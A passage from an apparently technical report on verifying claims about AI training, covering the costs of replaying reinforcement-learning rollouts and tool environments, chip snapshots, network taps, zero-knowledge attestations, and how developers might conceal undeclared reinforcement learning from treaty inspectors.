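The prover also has to do extra work at every step, however few steps the verifier checks. In Xia and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, making training exactly repeatable and recording it increased training time by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. At the upper end, this overhead would exceed that of the whole 8% audit. Saving checkpoints can also pause training, though Xia and colleagues cut each pause from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5 by writing the files in the background.

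### Replaying tools and environments

For mathematics problems, $E$ is close to zero. A reward model adds a little more. One of Gao and colleagues' runs reserved four of its 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but those four were busy only 7.4% of the time, so scoring used about 1% of the total GPU capacity.

Tools are a bigger problem. A coding agent may need its own container, an isolated copy of the software it is working on. Gao and colleagues measured a normal training step at 366 seconds, with 15% of that time spent starting containers. When environments failed, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting containers took up 78% of the rollout time. These failures occurred in about one in ten steps of their production runs.

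A verifier can check the model and the environment separately. It can score the agent's tokens using the stored replies, and run the recorded commands in a fresh container to see whether they produce the same replies. The second check needs no GPU. According to *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training agents that use tools, CPUs and memory are the bottleneck in starting environments.

Each step of Gao and colleagues' run has 128 rollouts, and scoring their text and repeating the update would take about one GPU-hour. Replaying the rollouts' commands would also take 6.4 container-hours if each rollout occupied a container for three minutes. Which costs more depends on the size of the containers and the rental prices of the machines. The balance can also change during a run. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51,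 so later steps would take longer to replay.

Unlike text, an environment usually has to run in order. To check the fiftieth command, the verifier must repeat the previous 49 or load a snapshot of the container, which adds to the storage needed. Extra machines can replay more episodes at once, but they can't shorten an episode in which the agent waits six hours for an experiment to finish.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes environment replay as confirming that the same environment, started with the same seed, produces the recorded transitions. Even a successful replay doesn't certify the training process, because the environment would respond the same way if the agent's commands had come from a different model.

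Some failures also can't be reproduced. When Chen and colleagues ran 960 rollouts at once and exceeded their account's limits, some containers failed to start and others took an hour. A verifier replaying a few of those rollouts on an idle system would probably see them succeed. To tell a real failure from an invented one, the verifier would need independent logs from the container service.

Other episodes can't be replayed safely. If an agent sent an email or bought something, repeating its commands would send the email or make the purchase again. For these actions, the verifier has to rely on records made at the time by the outside service or by a recorder that the prover doesn't control.

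## Proving the declared run and ruling out undeclared reinforcement learning

Suppose an audit replays every step of a declared run, including its rollouts and tool calls, and everything matches. The verifier then knows that the recorded computation leads from the initial weights to the final ones, and has good reason to think that the developer carried it out. But the transcript provides no evidence about other runs, other models or anything the developer did to the weights after the last checkpoint. Reuel and colleagues list proof-of-learning and verifying how developers use their chips as separate open problems.

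### Three claims about reinforcement learning

A developer who says "we used no reinforcement learning" might be making any of three claims. The table lists them in order of how much evidence each requires, starting with the least.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond a valid transcript |
|---|---|
| This run contained no reinforcement learning | Proof that the record includes every update, evidence of who wrote the data and how the developer selected it, and a definition of reinforcement learning that the verifier can apply |
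| This deployed model received none | The same evidence for every earlier run that shaped the weights, back to a random initialization, and a match between the deployed weights and the last checkpoint |
| This developer did none | An account of everything the developer's chips did, including rented ones, and evidence that it has no hidden chips |

This order assumes the developer built its models from scratch. A company that starts from someone else's open model may deploy a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning without having done any itself.

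Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work in a similar way, into checking that the declared uses of chips took place as described and followed the rules, and checking that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A verifier can skip some of these checks if it only wants to confirm how a developer made a particular model, but it needs all of them to confirm that something did not happen. The whole system is then only about as reliable as its weakest check, because a violator will choose that one to evade.

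### Matching snapshots from chips to transcripts

Shavit proposes to look for undeclared training on the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory to storage, and keeps a hash of the copy.
2. Inspectors later choose chips at random, check them for physical tampering and collect the hashes.
3. For each hash, the developer has to produce the copied weights and a transcript of the training run that led to them.
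4. The verifier checks the transcript and whether the run followed the rules.

A snapshot that fits no valid transcript is evidence of undeclared training. Snapshots have to be taken at random times, or the developer could load other weights just before each one. Developers also have to keep transcripts of their small runs, because a piece of a model's weights doesn't show how large the run that produced it was.

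The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run. Suppose a developer has $C$ chips, each doing $a$ operations per day, and inspections take place every $T$ days. To catch a run of $H$ operations with probability $p$, the inspectors have to examine at least

$$s = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

chips each time, where $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction $H/(aTC)$ is the share of the chips that the run needs, and $1-e^{-fT}$ is the chance that one of those chips took a snapshot during the period. The table applies the formula to a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, using Shavit's example values of one snapshot per chip every ten days, inspections every 30 days and a 90% chance of detection.

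| Size of run | Chips to inspect every 30 days |
|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations (Chinchilla, a language model from 2022) | about 1,100 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> (the MIRI treaty's limit on post-training) | about 6,300 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> (the smallest run that the treaty monitors) | about 63,000 |

If the rule permits runs of up to $H$ operations, these numbers are enough to catch only runs that reach $2H$. Snapshots from the first $H$ operations don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there.

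A reinforcement learning run can be much smaller than any of these. The worked example in the previous sections, with 1,000 steps, 512 rollouts per step and a 32-billion-parameter model, takes about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. One chip at full speed could do that in six days, so the run would more likely than not leave no snapshot. At a more realistic tenth of full speed, it would leave about six snapshots, but inspectors would have to examine nearly 40% of the 100,000 chips to have a 90% chance of finding one. Shavit says that his system does not cover small runs or the fine-tuning of existing models.

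Snapshots could work well for detecting larger undeclared reinforcement-learning runs. These runs spend most of their chip time generating rollouts, and Shavit suggests in a footnote that the firmware could also take snapshots of models that are generating text. A deployed model's weights don't change between releases, so a snapshot from a chip that serves customers should match a declared model exactly, after any declared conversion to lower precision. In an undeclared reinforcement-learning run, the generators load new weights after every few updates, so their snapshots would not match any declared model.

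But the match has to be exact, because a single step of reinforcement learning changes few of the 16-bit weights. A verifier that allowed a generous tolerance would accept a model partway through an undeclared run as a copy of the declared model.

Some chips would also go unmonitored. Developers have already bought hundreds of thousands of chips that may lack the necessary security features. Scientists use the same kinds of chip for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no reliable way to tell that work from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt a fraction of the chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer agrees to have monitored.

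### Observing the network

All the hashes in a training record come from the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer could produce a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place. Their blueprint for zero-knowledge proofs adds a device on the cables between servers that hashes the data passing through, independently of the trainer. Servers constantly exchange gradients and weights during training. If the training is deterministic, the trainer can later repeat a declared step and reproduce exactly the same traffic. If the traffic doesn't match, the cluster was running something other than the declared step.

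In the stronger version, the auditor owns and installs the device and relies on its physical security. The weaker version is a network card running signed firmware in the trainer's own cluster. It is quicker to introduce but protects less well against an attacker who can compromise the firmware or the supply chain.

A network device might also reveal undeclared reinforcement learning. When some machines generate rollouts and others train on them, the training machines repeatedly send out new weights and receive finished text, which doesn't happen in ordinary pretraining. This use is plausible, but the blueprint doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. The device also monitors only traffic between servers, not between chips inside one server, and only on clusters where someone has installed it.

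The engineering is unfinished too. The device has to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and the auditor needs a fixed way to match bytes on the cable to parts of the computation. Baker and colleagues add that the traffic must be unencrypted, or the developer must share the key. Observing all communication between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster.

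### Attesting that a phase is absent

Before a run begins, a trainer following the blueprint can publish commitments to claims about it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give as examples a maximum number of operations and the "absence of a particular phase such as RL". The proof of each training step must then also show that the claims still hold. For a limit on operations, the proof adds the step's operations to a running total and checks that it is still below the limit. The designers note that the same method can keep a separate tally for each kind of training, which a cap on reinforcement learning would require.

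Proving one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take a cluster of 1,024 GPUs about seven hours by the blueprint's estimates, so the auditor can't ask for a proof of every step. The auditor would have to sample steps and could miss a brief phase of forbidden training, just as it could when replaying sampled steps.

A claim that reinforcement learning is absent also needs a test for its presence. The auditor sees only a hash of the trainer's specification, so a public program has to inspect the specification inside the proof and report whether it describes reinforcement learning. What the claim means depends on what that program looks for:

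| The program looks for | Training it would flag | Training it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the model during the run | PPO, GRPO, on-policy distillation | DPO on fixed pairs, weighted training on stored answers |
| Example weights that depend on the current model | PPO and GRPO with importance ratios, DPO, some reweighted supervised training | Stored answers with fixed weights |
| Negative example weights | GRPO updates on stored answers | Correct answers only, each with a weight of 1 |

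Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, so a program that checked only for sampling would miss a method they want flagged. A program that checked for weights that depend on the current model would catch DPO, but also flag some methods that most developers call supervised.

If a model is trained on its own correct answers, and those answers were generated before the run, no program that reads only the specification can flag this training. Enforcing a rule that counts it as reinforcement learning also requires examining the data and the starting weights.

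The blueprint allows claims about data, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of it. The classifier could in principle test how probable the text is under the starting weights, but it would then have the same weaknesses as that test, such as sensitivity to paraphrasing.

If someone builds the system, it could verify that a run contained no reinforcement learning before it could verify a run that did, because ruling out reinforcement learning needs only the protocol for ordinary pretraining and an agreed test, without the extension for rollouts and rewards. A developer that used a permitted amount of reinforcement learning would therefore have to wait longer for a way to prove its compliance than one that used none.

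### Binding the deployed model to the record

A clean record protects the public only if the developer deploys the model that the record describes. In Training Witnesses, the verifier receives the released weights and checks that they match a state in the signed chain. Liu and Sharma prove a bound on the chance that weights from outside the chain will pass.

Their system certifies models whose weights the verifier can inspect. Many companies offer their models only over the internet, in which case the verifier needs access to the chips that serve the model or a way to test its answers. With the declared weights and the random seeds, the verifier could use Karvonen and colleagues' token check on a sample of answers, though the check may not detect a change as small as a few updates to the same model.

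The verifier has to repeat the comparison for as long as the model is in use, because developers regularly fine-tune deployed models, for example to fix unsafe behaviour. Each change breaks the match with the old record, and the developer has to add the new training to the record before the verifier can confirm the match again.

### Three cases of undeclared reinforcement learning

Consider three ways in which a developer's declaration could be incomplete:

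- **Inside the run.** The developer declares supervised training, but part of the run is reinforcement learning.
- **A separate run.** The developer trains another model with reinforcement learning and doesn't declare it. That model then writes data for the declared run.
- **After the run.** The declared run is honest, but the developer later gives the finished model a short stage of reinforcement learning.

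| Evidence | Inside the run | A separate run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of declared steps | Reveals extra updates in the steps it checks, but not mislabelled rollouts | No | No |
| Likelihood test on the declared data | Possibly | Only if the verifier has the other model | No |
| Attestation about the specification | Reveals sampling within the run | No | No |
| Comparison of deployed weights with the record | No | No | Reveals that the weights changed |
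| Chip snapshots | Possibly | If one catches the other model | If one catches the altered model |
| Accounting for chip use | If generation took much extra time | If the run exceeds the margin of error | Unlikely for a short run |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | If someone who knows reveals it | If someone who knows reveals it | If someone who knows reveals it |

Undeclared reinforcement learning inside a declared run could show up in records of chip use. Baker and colleagues propose comparing sensor measurements, such as power consumption, with what the declared work should need. If generation takes four times as much chip time as the updates, the declared supervised training would account for only a fifth of the total, and the job would look strangely slow. The records have to cover every machine that could have generated the text, because generating rollouts uses a chip in much the same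 way as answering customers.

A verifier cannot detect the separate run from the record of the declared run, because everything in that record can be true. The developer could truthfully attest that the declared run contained no reinforcement learning, but could not truthfully claim to have done none. Whether the deployed model "received" any reinforcement learning depends on whether the rule counts skills learned by imitating another model.

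In this case, the verifier should start with the dataset's origin. If the developer says a model wrote the data, the verifier can ask for that model and its training record. If the developer says people wrote it, a detector may indicate that a model did, but it can't show that the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence of training after the declared run, but it can't identify the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning would also change the weights, and so would an undeclared conversion to lower precision. A mismatch therefore justifies demanding the missing transcript, but not immediately accusing the developer. If the developer keeps the altered model for its own use, the verifier has no deployed copy to compare and has to rely on evidence about the developer as a whole, from its chips and staff.

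### Baker and colleagues on six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on AI. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Proof-of-learning should be paired with the sensors, because re-running training checks whether the declared work is genuine and the sensors check whether there was computing capacity left for any other work.

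They conclude that governments could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI, meaning the work of thousands of chips over several months. They identified ways to evade the layers and found a plausible answer to each. A footnote explains that a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data would be within scope, but a rule about all of it might not be, because a developer could break it with little computation. A complete ban on reinforcement learning might be out of scope for the same reason.

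If sensors can account for the use of 100,000 chips to within 1%, up to 30,000 chip-days could go unexplained over 30 days. The 1,000-step run described above would need only about 60 chip-days at a tenth of full speed.

Baker and colleagues also expect developers to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections built into chips, and nobody has a complete method for detecting data or code designed to fool a partial re-run. Measurements such as power use may distinguish training from deployment, but they are too coarse to enforce a ban on one type of training.

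Methods that rely on people are available sooner. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so hiding work on that scale would require many people to keep quiet. A short reinforcement-learning run may need only a few people. Baker and colleagues add that automation could reduce the number of people who know about any project, which would further weaken methods that rely on them.

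### Scher and colleagues on a treaty

Scher and colleagues rely less on reconstructing a run afterwards. Under their draft treaty, a developer planning a run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations must first report all its training code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country can refuse permission for the run. The treaty's technical body can approve small changes in advance, monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, including the final model.

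The treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but a developer using it can't fully meet the duty to report all data in advance. The developer can supply the prompts and the reward program, but not rollouts that don't exist yet. If the list permitted reinforcement learning, the inspectors would need a rule for data generated during the run, such as the numbered log and assigned seeds described earlier. If the list excluded it, reading the code beforehand would be a strong check that the declared run didn't use it, but wouldn't show where the submitted data came from.

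Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations need no approval and receive no oversight. The 1,000-step example uses about a twentieth of that, so it would be legal and inspectors would not see it. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained on so little computation have so far seemed harmless. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on a capable existing model, because a small run builds on what the model has already learned. The treaty's lower limit on post-training prevents only large modifications of models that are already public.

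To find undeclared runs, the treaty would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They call it a significant challenge to give countries justified confidence that no other party has a secret project on undeclared chips. They propose combining inspections with intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower protections.

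Within the monitored facilities, inspectors would first distinguish chips that train models from chips that run them. Reinforcement learning uses chips for both. If generation takes four-fifths of a run's chip time, most of the chips would appear to be running an existing model, which the treaty allows.

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but warned that new methods could undermine it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that many verification methods depend on details of today's pretraining and may need changes for other approaches. The treaty's designers are especially concerned about an innovation that makes much better use of the computation spent on fine-tuning or running models. It could arrive with little warning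 and would let developers achieve more with runs too small for the treaty to monitor.
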